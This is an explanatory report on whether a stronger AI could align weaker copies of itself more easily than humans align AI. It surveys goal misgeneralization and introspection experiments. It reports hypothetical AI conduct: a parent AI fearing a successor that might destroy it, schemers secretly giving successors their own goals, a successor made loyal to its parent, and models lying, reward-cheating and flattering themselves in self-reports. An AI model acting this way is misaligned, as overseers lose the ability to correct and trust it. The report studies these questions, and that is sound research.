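# Could a stronger AI align weaker copies of itself more easily than humans align AI?

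## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The makers are usually people, but an AI can also make other AIs. Companies already use large models to produce smaller ones that cost less to run. An advanced AI with a lot of work and a limited supply of chips would have the same motive, and might produce thousands of less capable versions of itself that need less computing power to share the work. It would then have its own alignment problem, because a worker with some other goal would be useless to it at best.

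Some people expect a stronger AI to align weaker copies of itself much more easily than humans align AI. They argue that it knows what it wants, can read and change every number inside the copy, and is smart enough to catch the copy misbehaving. Others answer that any trainer has to specify the goal, check whether the student learned it, and keep that goal from changing afterwards, and that greater intelligence removes only part of this work.

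In this report, the *parent* is the stronger AI that makes or trains the copies. A *weaker copy* is a less capable system that the parent makes from itself. A *successor* is a new system more capable than the AI that builds it.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and nobody writes them by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until its performance improves (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

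Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a *base model*, which has broad knowledge but no particular job. Developers then train it further for use. They may show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Pretraining accounts for most of the data and computation. It also leaves the base model with tendencies, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) warns that these may be hard to overwrite later.

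Developers choose a *training objective*, the score that training pushes the model to improve, but they don't write a goal into the finished network's code. The model's *learned goal*, the one it in fact pursues, may differ from the training objective. Talk of a model's goals is also partly shorthand. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) says that words such as "goal" and "fear" may be metaphors. He holds that his argument doesn't require an AI to have mental states, because a capable system that carries out complex plans will act as if it had them. A parent AI that "wants" something can be read the same way.

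### What "aligned" means when the parent is the reference point

A copy is *aligned to the parent* if it pursues what the parent wants, whether or not that is good for humans. In an example from Salib, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes out of training liking to bend metal, because that was how it earned its reward. A copy that bends metal all day is aligned to this parent but misaligned to the developers. A copy that casts paper clips in a mold would suit the developers better but would be misaligned to the parent.

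So a finding that strong AI systems can easily align weaker copies would be good or bad news depending on the parent. Developers could get many cheap, trustworthy systems by aligning just one parent, but a parent that does not serve them well would pass its fault on to its copies just as easily.

### Three kinds of weaker copy

How hard it is to align a weaker copy depends on how much copying changes the network, and the methods in use vary greatly in how much they change it.

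The mildest way to make a weaker copy is to keep the weights the same and cut the thinking time. Many current systems write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can use more computation for those steps. A parent could run itself with a low limit on that computation to get a weaker worker that uses less of it. Since the weights are identical, the copy already has any goals they encode, so there is almost nothing left to align.

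Even an exact copy may not be aligned with its parent. Salib points out that if the parent's goal refers to itself, as in "maximize the metal that *I* bend", an exact duplicate has a goal of the same form with a different "I", and the two compete for metal. He thinks such self-referring goals are likely to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what it does and not for what happens in the world at large. He adds that large groups of agents, such as corporations, often behave in ways that none of their members intends. A commenter on the forum post *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* observed that copying a language model does not guarantee that the character it plays will stay the same. Two runs of the same weights under different instructions can behave quite differently, and a run with little time to think might skip the deliberation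 in which the parent's priorities appear.

*Quantization* stores each of a network's weights in fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory and computation. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit weight can take 16. Rounding to fewer values shifts the weights slightly. The copy keeps the parent's structure and approximately its weights, so it probably keeps most of the parent's dispositions, but only experiments can show whether it keeps the parent's goals.

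*Distillation* produces a different network by training a smaller model to reproduce the parent's outputs. It can take very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Part of the difficulty is that the student in such a case was already a trained model. Its weights come from elsewhere, and it learns from the parent only through the examples the parent gives it. If those examples fit several goals, nothing in the procedure ensures that the student ends up with the right one. Gatlen, writing about whether two AI systems could build a joint successor, doubted that values can move easily between networks, since a model's values are "fused together with its entire architecture". That doubt applies fully to distillation but hardly at all to quantization, which keeps the architecture along with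 the values.

The claim that a parent can easily align its copies is therefore almost trivial for a copy that only thinks less, plausible for a quantized copy, and an open question for a distilled one. Evidence about one method is weak evidence about another. The methods can also be combined, since a parent could distill a small model and then quantize it to get workers that need very little compute.

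### The argument, step by step

The case for the optimistic view runs as follows.

1. The parent knows its own goals.
2. The parent has *white-box access* to the copy: it can read and change the copy's weights and internal activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs), as well as see its outputs.
3. The parent is clever enough to check whether the copy behaves as it should.
4. The lack of these advantages is what makes alignment hard for human developers.
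5. So aligning a weaker copy to its parent is easier than aligning an AI to humans.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, because the first three premises only list things the parent has. Those things give the parent an advantage over human developers only if the developers lack them and the lack is a real source of their difficulties. The contrast in white-box access is weaker than it looks, because a company that trains a model also holds its weights and can inspect and edit them at will. Premise 2 therefore counts in the parent's favor only if the parent can do more with the weights than people can.

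The trainer has three tasks. It must *specify* the goal by putting it in a form that training can use, such as a reward, a set of examples or a written instruction. It must *verify* that the student learned this goal and not a similar one. And it must *stabilize* the goal, so that it survives further training, new kinds of work and later copying. Premise 1 is about specifying, and premises 2 and 3 are mostly about verifying. None of the premises is directly about stabilizing, although a parent that can verify with little effort may do so often and therefore notice drift early.

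The conclusion might be true for a reason that the list leaves out. "Easier" can mean that the trainer is more likely to succeed, or that success requires less. A weaker copy can do its parent only limited harm, and a parent that can stop it at any time may accept rough obedience, whereas humans facing a much more capable system would need something close to certainty. This makes aligning a single copy easier, but it helps less if the parent releases a very large number of copies that share the same flaw.

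### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Specifying a goal and verifying that the student has learned it are separate tasks, because a trainer can specify the goal perfectly and still end up with a student that pursues a different one. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which the student learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One used a video game in which a mouse runs through a maze with keys and chests. The mouse picks up any key it comes across, and opening a chest uses up one key. The researchers rewarded the agent only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that hunted for keys scored well. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with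 twice as many keys as chests.

The agent still navigated competently, but it routinely made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now worthless. Sometimes it mistook the collected keys shown in a corner of the screen for keys it could pick up, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues describe what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this happened because keys provided a more frequent signal than chests and were correlated with the reward throughout training.

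The paper also defines goal misgeneralization formally. Let R be the reward that the trainer intends and R′ the reward that the agent's behavior appears to maximize. The failure occurs when the agent, in an environment unlike the training one, scores low on R because it is competently pursuing some R′ ≠ R. To separate this from incompetence, the definition compares the probability of the agent's path τ if it came from an agent with some goal, p_agt(τ), with its probability if it came from a mechanism with no goal, p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization requires low reward together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. The test worked in a small grid world, where it gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked steadily to the goal's former location, and 0.0674 to one that got stuck. The computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so this test can't determine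 what goal a language model is pursuing.

A badly chosen reward causes a different failure, in which the model behaves wrongly but scores well. The key collector scored poorly despite having a good reward, because the difference between keys and chests had never mattered in its training mazes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah and colleagues, describes a similar case, in which an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. Agents that trained only on short episodes kept collecting shields in longer ones and gathered fewer apples as a result.

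The known remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and the learned one lead to different behavior. Agents that trained on episodes long enough to include stretches without monsters behaved almost exactly as intended. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the coin always lay at the far end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the end and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returned to the keys and chests and sorted the mazes by whether an agent seeking keys would behave differently from one seeking chests. The two would behave nearly alike in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, but differently in most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests.

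These results come from small game-playing agents whose goals the researchers inferred from behavior, and how much they apply to large language models is a separate question. But the lesson for the numbered argument does not depend on scale. A parent could know its goals exactly, write a flawless reward and still get a copy that collects keys. This is one of the main reasons Salib concludes that AI systems would find alignment about as hard as humans do.

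### Four cases, and what the successor debate can tell us

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, contrasts ordinary machine learning, where people supervise models weaker than themselves, with the situation that worries alignment researchers, where people will have to supervise models much smarter than they are. If the trainer is an AI, there are two more cases, since it can also be stronger or weaker than the model it trains.

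| Case | Can the trainer judge the student's work unaided? | What must the trainer pass on? | Where does the student start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans train a weaker AI | Mostly | Human intentions, never written out in full | A network trained largely on human text |
| Humans train a stronger AI | Not on the hardest work | The same | The same |
| An AI trains a stronger successor | Not on the hardest work | The parent's learned goals | A new network, or the parent's after more training |
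| An AI trains a weaker copy | Mostly | The parent's learned goals | The parent's own weights, or a smaller network trained on its outputs |

The optimistic argument compares the last row with the second. Comparing the last row with the first is a fairer test of what the parent gains by being an AI, because in both rows the trainer is more capable than the system being trained. Human developers were in that position for years. The key collector dates from that period, and its trainers understood the game far better than it did.

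Almost all the published arguments are about the third row. Salib asks whether an AI would risk improving itself. Gatlen responds to *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a system called Agent-4 builds and aligns a more powerful Agent-5 within about a month. Gatlen's intuitive estimate of the chance of sufficient alignment in that time was 7.4 percent. Only some of this reasoning applies to weaker copies.

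An AI's reasons to fear a stronger successor do not apply to a weaker copy, which would not replace it. Salib's case rests on the idea that an improved AI threatens the original in the way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people, and Gatlen expects Agent-4 to stall because Agent-5 would make it obsolete. Salib's point about novelty also applies only in part. He argues that a successor must be free to find new and better strategies and may come to value them for their own sake, as when it discovers casting and loses interest in bending. A copy that only has to do a simpler version of its parent's work has less reason to invent new strategies.

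The problems of training still apply when the student is weaker than its parent. Goal misgeneralization can occur whenever the training situations fail to distinguish the intended goal from some substitute, and a small student can learn a substitute as readily as a large one. The parent's learned goals are also encoded in its weights in a form that nobody can currently just read out, whether the student will be stronger or weaker.

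One argument from the debate about AI successors applies more strongly when an AI is aligning a weaker copy of itself. Another commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* expects alignment to be substantially easier for AI systems because of *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training process to settle on some solutions and not others. On this view, any two machine-learning processes resemble each other much more than either resembles whatever produced human minds, so training would already tend to give an AI a student with a mind like its own. The AI would need neither self-knowledge nor clever checking, and the argument should hold best for a copy made directly from the parent. But this is an expectation, not a measurement, and a copy could resemble its parent in general without having the parent's goals.

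### Clymer's chain, and the retort

In the best-known hopeful account of AI aligning AI, each system aligns a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Josh Clymer describes it in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. People first build an AI of roughly human ability that they can trust. That AI builds a slightly more capable one that is still trustworthy, and the process repeats, so no system ever has to align one vastly smarter than itself.

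Clymer explains how a trainer could supervise a student that is somewhat ahead of it. Suppose the trainer can handle research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, and the student is meant to handle 24-month tasks. Many copies of the trainer could work together to grade one piece of the student's work. The trainer could also grade work it could not have done itself by holding back the answers, such as when it asks the student to forecast events that have already happened. As the systems become more capable, the labor available for checking grows too.

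Critics in the comments replied that the first step assumes a system that people have already aligned, which is the point in dispute, and that supervision is only as good as the supervisor. Clymer accepts that someone must align a first system, but argues that it need not be much smarter than humans or do more work than humans can evaluate. He requires only that it reliably follow instructions on research tasks much like those it trained on, and that it can build a system that follows instructions in more situations, not that one could safely make it "god emperor". This makes the first step much easier but doesn't prove that anyone can take it. Each generation must also preserve the goal. If each did so with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, ten generations would preserve it with a probability of about 90 percent.

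A parent that makes weaker copies is better placed than any link in this chain. Because the copies are never more capable than the parent, it has less need for ways to grade work beyond its own level. If the parent makes every copy itself, each is one step from the original. Long chains form only if the copies make copies of their own.

*Making deals with early schemers*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues against this. It discusses AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are not yet capable enough to take over. Such a system might try to give its successor the same goals. Redwood Research doubts that it could, because the lab that built it failed to align it, and the system would have to work in secret and with less feedback.

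The retort has real force, but it applies only to a parent that came out misaligned. If the lab succeeded with the parent, that success is a reason for optimism about the parent's own attempts. Secrecy is a handicap only for a parent with overseers to hide from. And the lab was trying to instill a goal from outside, whereas the parent's existence shows that training can produce a system with the parent's goals. Repeating a result should be easier than reaching an arbitrary target. That last reply supports what Redwood Research calls *convergence*, in which the student turns out similar without anyone steering it. It does not show that a parent can put a goal of its choice into a student. Redwood Research is wary even of convergence between successive models, because developers may change the training data from one to the next and because selfish preferences rule it out. Changed data is not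 a concern for a copy made from the parent's own weights, but selfish preferences are just as much of a problem.

A Redwood Research post raises a second difficulty, which a strong trainer is no better able to solve than a weak one. An AI may not have had much time to reflect on its own values, which would make it unclear what it should align the student *to*. The post considers solving this by making the student loyal to the parent, whatever the parent turns out to want. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does this by giving Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. A parent that wants to give its student more than this *deference goal* has to be able to specify its own goals.

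## Whether a trained AI knows its own goals

The first premise is that the parent knows its own goals. This would be true of a hypothetical AI whose programmers wrote its goal as an explicit formula that scores every outcome. Such an AI could pass its goal on by copying the formula. A trained neural network contains no such formula, so whether the premise holds for it depends on what "its goals" refers to.

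### Four meanings of "its goals"

Salib's paper clip AI can illustrate all four meanings of "goal". Its training objective is a score that rises with each paper clip it makes. Its learned goal is bending metal. If its owner asked what it wants and it answered that it wants to help the factory run well, that would be its stated goal, which matches neither of the others. The fourth is the goal it would endorse on reflection, after discovering the other three and thinking about how they conflict. It might decide that bending was an accident of its training and that paper clips are what matter, or it might still prefer bending.

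| Meaning | In the paper clip AI | How the AI could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | A score for each paper clip | Read the training code, if it has access |
| Learned goal | Bending metal | Study its weights, watch its own behavior, or introspect |
| Stated goal | "Helping the factory run well" | Ask itself, though the answer may be false |
| Goal endorsed on reflection | Undecided until it reflects | Reflect, with a result that may depend on how it does so |

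The parent normally wants its copies to pursue its learned goal, so premise 1 supports the argument only if it is true of that goal. The training objective is the easiest goal for an AI to look up, but the AI can infer little from it about its learned goal. An AI in *AI 2027* has this problem and is unsure which of its drives are its real goals.

People are in much the same position as a trained AI. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, so genetic fitness is something like our training objective. Salib points out that nobody knew this before Darwin, and that learning it has not made people care more about genetic fitness than about food. He asks how many people would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for a guarantee that their descendants would be 20 percent more fertile.

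### The copyable objective and the hidden goal

Salib first explains why aligning an AI might be easier for another AI than for humans. Human goals are complicated and ill-defined, and people cannot fully see their own, so they cannot copy them into an AI's training setup. But an AI's training objective is a piece of code. The parent, which he calls AI1, could find that code and paste it into the training setup of a second system, AI2.

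He adds that a pasted objective might reward AI2 only for the clips AI2 makes, which would make the two systems competitors. To avoid this, AI1 could train both systems on one shared instance of the function, running on the same hardware and storing its value in the same place, so that anything that raises one system's score also raises the other's. AI1 could also retrain itself to become AI2. If AI1's goal were the training objective, either method would look like a very strong guarantee of alignment.

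But AI1 may not care about the objective, or even know that it exists. Goal misgeneralization left AI1 valuing bending. Now AI1 trains AI2 on the same score. AI2 discovers casting, which earns more reward because it produces more clips, and comes to value casting.

AI2 is more capable than AI1 and uses up metal on something AI1 does not value. AI1 would have reason to stop it, and AI2, expecting this, would have reason to destroy AI1 first. Salib concludes that AI1 would do better not to build AI2.

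AI1 would need to give AI2 its own liking for bending. It cannot copy that liking directly, because it is not stored in any one place among AI1's billions of weights. AI1 would first have to interpret the network, which Salib points out human developers cannot yet do either.

Salib's example may make the parent's task look easier than it would be. "Bending metal" is a short phrase, and an AI that valued bending metal could easily notice that it did. Salib says in a footnote that real learned goals are unlikely to look so coherent to humans. But he also argues that training tends to favor goals that are easy to plan around, since it is easier to decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food than about distant descendants. If so, learned goals should be fairly concrete, and therefore easier to detect.

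The argument depends on AI1 not understanding its own network. Salib writes that AI1 could bind AI2 to its real goals only if it could first "fully interpret them", and he limits this claim to current machine learning. A parent much better than people at reading networks could look for the preference in its own weights and then write a new objective that rewards bending. AI2 might still learn some substitute for that objective, but the parent would at least be training toward the right target. Requiring full interpretation also seems too demanding, since AI1 could avoid the disaster in the example just by knowing that it would object to casting.

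Salib does not discuss a second way to drop the assumption, which is that AI1 might know its goals without reading its weights. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger: a person knows whether she is hungry without watching her behavior or consulting any evidence. Philosophers call this *privileged access*, a way of knowing one's own mental states that is not open to anyone else. If AI systems have something like it for their goals, a parent could say what it wants, and its statement would be better evidence than an outsider's guess.

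This matters mainly for distilled copies and copies that the parent trains further, since a copy with the parent's own weights already likes bending.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

In this report, *introspection* means a model reporting facts about itself that it does not merely infer from its own outputs or its training text. This excludes many correct self-descriptions, such as when a model describes itself as a language model, which it may do only because its developers trained it to say so.

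In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can introspect by comparing how well it and a second model could predict its behavior. They asked the model hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete a certain sentence, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. Then they compared its predictions with its responses to the actual prompts in separate conversations. Models did badly at first, so the researchers fine-tuned each one on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same kind of facts about the first. If the training examples were all that mattered, the second model should have predicted the first model's behavior equally well, but the first model did better.

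Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. On tasks that neither had trained on, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without asking it anything about itself. Its predictions afterward matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

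Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior by *self-simulation*, in which the network internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the sentiment of a movie review or the name of the main character in a story they would write, since such outputs are probably too long to work out in advance. Models also predicted themselves no better than other models did when the question was whether they would abandon an answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 percent.

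Self-simulation only lets a model predict its next answer. The paper clip AI could predict every one of its choices this way and still not notice that they all favor bending. The questions about wealth-seeking options come closest to testing whether a model knows its goals, but each concerns a single choice.

Critics doubt that a model's advantage over other models in predicting itself comes from introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the possibility that it comes from inherent differences between the models, such as different training data or inductive biases. Models predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. If similarity explains the advantage, a parent should also be able to predict a copy made from its own weights unusually well. This would help it verify the copy, but would not show the parent what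 its own goals are.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a process counts as introspection only if it yields information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. The paper tests this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models could sometimes tell whether their temperature was high or low, but they were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, this is because wild text suggests a high temperature to any reader.

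The stricter definition is the right one for testing the optimistic argument, because premise 4 requires the parent to have something that human developers lack. A parent might well identify its goals correctly by studying its own output, but developers can study the same output, so any advantage it had over them would come only from being cleverer.

### Can a model describe what it has learned to want?

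A goal is closer to a standing tendency than to a single answer. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained tendencies into models by example, without training the models to describe themselves, and then asked the models about those tendencies. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three experiments on openly available models. In separate experiments, they fine-tuned models to prefer gambles to safe payoffs, to write insecure code, and to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get its conversation partner to say a certain word without using the word itself or revealing its aim.

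The researchers then asked the models questions, such as whether they preferred risk or safety, how secure their code was, and which word they wanted the user to say, and counted how often the answers matched the trained tendency. With a very small adjustment to a single layer of the network, the gambling model answered correctly every time and the insecure coder 85 percent of the time. The game players answered correctly 66 percent of the time when the word was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring". A much larger adjustment raised these last two figures to 72 and 68 percent.

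Make Me Say is the only one of the three that involves anything like an aim, and it produced the weakest results. Still, a model that had only practiced getting another player to say a word could often name that word, which is some evidence for premise 1.

The effect may not be evidence of introspection, however. Bozoukov and colleagues found that they could reproduce nearly all of it by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations. A nudge toward the idea of risk would make a model both choose gambles and say "risk" when asked about itself, without any connection between the two. The lists for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing the overlap between them changed little. The researchers think the models may adopt a separate "self-aware persona" for each context. If so, a model that can describe one of its tendencies may be unable to describe another,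 and a parent would need to check each goal separately.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to the question of learned goals. They invented 100 pairings of a character with a kind of object, such as Gregor Samsa and washing machines, and gave each pairing hidden preferences. Every object had five attributes, for example price and noise, and the character's value for an object x was

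U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the weight the character puts on attribute i, between −100 and 100, and the fraction rescales each attribute from 0 to 1. The researchers drew the weights at random so that the models could not guess them from common sense. They trained the models on pairs of objects, each pair labeled with the object the character would choose, and no training example stated a weight. In a separate conversation, they then asked the models to state the weights.

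To score the answers, the researchers inferred from each model's choices the weights it was effectively using. In an early version of a 32-billion-parameter model, these weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, so the model had largely learned the preferences. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.) The weights the model stated had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones it was using. After more training on choices alone, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83, so the model learned to describe the preferences long after it learned to act on them.

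Smaller models in the same family reached about 0.9 on choices, but their statements about their preferences never caught up. In two sizes the statements tended to point in the wrong direction, which the researchers could not explain. Part of the problem seems to be where in the network the preferences are stored. When the researchers limited training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, it became much better at describing its preferences, perhaps because information in early layers is available to the parts of the network that put things into words.

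Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell whether a model's accurate report of an internal state depends on that state. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes that it may not. Atkinson's team measured how far the same parts of a model drove both its choices and its statements. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, models with accurate statements averaged 0.34 and models with inaccurate ones averaged 0.08. A parent could run this test on itself before trusting its own account of its goals. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the test can distinguish groups of models but can't certify any one model. Developers who hold the weights can run it too.

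This is the most favorable evidence that a trained system could come to state its own learned goal, but it has limits. The preferences consisted of five numbers in a simple formula. They also belonged to fictional characters, so the model was reporting what Gregor Samsa would want from a washing machine, not what it wants itself.

### Can a model notice its own thoughts?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed the problem of lucky reports by inserting a known concept for the model to report. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations that a given word produces in a Claude model, made by Anthropic, then added that pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 percent of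 trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before using the word, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model had to say the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but the experimenter replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for having said it.

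So the models have some access to a record of what they were about to do, a kind of self-knowledge that an outside reader of the text lacks. But a goal has to operate across thousands of tasks, unlike a momentary intention to say a word, and it may never appear in the activations as an idea that a model could notice. The invented reasons should also worry a parent, because a system that explains why it meant to say "bread" when it didn't could give an equally fluent and false account of why it bends metal.

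Success also depended on how the model was asked. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, its answers suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which builds on Lindsey's work, concludes that a model can detect something without knowing what it is. A parent that can sense an unusual state in itself but can't identify it has learned nothing it could write into a copy's training.

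### What models say about their behavior in general

The experiments above looked at facts that researchers had recently trained or inserted into a model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied behavior that models already have. They ran nine existing tests on 12 entries from six companies, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests covered behavior such as giving in to a user's pushback, cheating to get a reward, and lying under pressure. For each test, they measured how often a model misbehaved in each situation, asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

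When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behavior barely correlated with what they did (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.19 when a model could see its own record in other situations, and to 0.24 when it could see the exact test questions. Showing a model the same questions and asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave gave a higher correlation, 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide still to a model's behavior, at 0.35. Models also described their own behavior more favorably than that of AI agents in general.

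These figures suggest that a model asked about itself mostly answers from a general theory of AI assistants. That theory may be accurate, but a parent needs to know its own goals in particular. If it relied on such answers to build a copy, the copy would have a slightly flattering version of a typical assistant's goals, not necessarily the parent's own.

The measure can find self-knowledge only where models differ from each other. They hardly differed on some tests, although on others most of the variation was specific to each model. A model may also have known its tendencies and preferred not to admit them. The researchers could not fully rule this out, and a parent working for its own purposes would have less reason to hide anything from itself.

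Blandfort and Pawar offer a possible explanation for why models can state Gregor Samsa's preferences but not their own rate of giving in to users. They suggest that the answer to one prompt exists in the computation that produces it, so training can connect a report to it. A rate across many situations exists only as the overall result of the weights, and no single run of the network contains it. This fits the other results fairly well. Samsa's weighting of price against noise affects every choice between washing machines, so the network has to represent it somehow each time it chooses. If a parent's learned goal is also a weighting that the network uses in each decision, the parent could perhaps learn to report it. But if the goal is a pattern that emerges from thousands of separate habits, the parent would have to discover it from a record of what it has done, as an observer would.

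Another difficulty is that training a model to know itself better can change the model. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed their behavior, so they were partly describing how they used to behave. A parent that tried to learn its goals this way could end up with slightly different goals from the ones it set out to learn.

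It is unclear whether more capable systems will do better. Lindsey's two most capable models had the greatest introspective awareness, and in Atkinson and colleagues' main experiment only the largest model learned to describe what it had learned. But Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-reports from smaller models to the most advanced ones, although their data cannot rule out a small one. Researchers are also training models to explain their own activations, which might change these findings. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests that introspection might allow models to articulate "internal objectives" that human observers cannot see. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says it is still debated whether language models have privileged access at all.

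The evidence so far does not support premise 1 when "its goals" means the learned goal. It does show that a system can state a simple preference it learned only from examples, which is more than Salib's black-box account of goals would suggest.

### Recognizing a good result without describing it

The optimistic argument could still work if the parent can't describe its goals. Many people can't define good music but know it when they hear it. The parent could likewise approve or disapprove of what a copy does and use those judgments as the training signal.

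The washing machine experiment supports the first half of this. The early version of the model chose in line with the hidden preferences, but its descriptions of them were nearly worthless. Small models still showed this pattern at the end of training.

The difficulty is in what a verdict can transmit. In Atkinson and colleagues' formula, the choice between objects A and B depends only on the difference in their value:

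U(A) − U(B) = Σ pᵢ · (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

If A and B have the same noise level, the noise term is zero, whatever weight the character puts on noise. If this is true of every pair, the choices contain no information about that weight, and a student that learns from them can end up with any value for it. Suppose the paper clip parent judges a copy's work and sees only clips made by bending. Its verdicts will favor more clips over fewer, but they won't show whether it cares about bending. The copy may learn to want paper clips however they are made, in which case it will start casting them when someone gives it a mold.

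The parent would recognize this as wrong as soon as it saw it. But to prevent it, the parent would have to include some cast clips among the examples, and it would only know to do that if it suspected that it cares how a clip is made. So recognition still requires some self-knowledge, to choose which cases to judge. The parent could instead judge a huge variety of cases and hope that some of them separate its real goal from the substitutes. This worked for the washing machines, where Atkinson and colleagues needed only 16 choices to estimate the weights a model was using. But they had written the list of five attributes themselves and knew that the formula was a simple sum, whereas a parent that doesn't know what its goal consists of has no such list.

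A parent's verdicts might also not match the goal it learned. Its answer to "Is this good work?" is a statement, and it may approve of what a good assistant ought to approve of while acting on something else. This could not happen in the washing machine experiment, because the choices were exactly what the researchers had trained. How often a capable model's judgments of others' work agree with its own conduct is a separate empirical question, and the flattering self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar found are a reason not to assume that the two agree.

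The parent also has to judge some decisions whose results will take years to appear, so it can only predict them. This is a smaller problem for a parent with weaker copies than for one with a stronger successor, since most of the copies' work will be simple enough for the parent to check soon after they finish it.

Human developers already train models on verdicts of this kind when they reward the outputs that people prefer. Recognition therefore puts the parent in the same position as human developers, though it may be able to collect far more verdicts than people could by running many instances of itself as judges. More verdicts help if they cover more kinds of case, but a million verdicts about bent clips are no more useful than a hundred.

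Recognition also leaves out the goal the parent would endorse on reflection, because a verdict reflects what the parent values when it gives it. If the parent later concluded that its liking for bending was only an accident of training, its copies would already have learned that preference from its judgments. Copies whose goal was to defer to the parent would follow when it changed its mind, but copies that had learned to value bending would go on bending.

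## Ways to give a copy the parent's goals

A trainer usually specifies a goal in writing, as a reward, a set of examples or an instruction. A parent that can't describe its learned goal has four other options. It can copy its own weights, which already encode the goal. It can distill its outputs into another network. It can repeat the training that gave it the goal. Or it can give the copy a deference goal, which is to do whatever the parent wants.

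| Route | What reaches the copy | What can go missing | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Every disposition that the weights encode | The parent's instructions, memory and thinking time | The goal refers to its owner |
| Distill the outputs | The parent's behavior on the training prompts | Anything those prompts do not bring out | A new situation separates the parent's goal from a substitute |
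| Repeat the training | The data, rewards and environments | Whatever the parent owed to chance or to its size | The goal was an accident of one training run |
| Give a deference goal | A pointer to the parent | The content of the goal | The copy cannot find out or guess what the parent wants |

### Copying the weights

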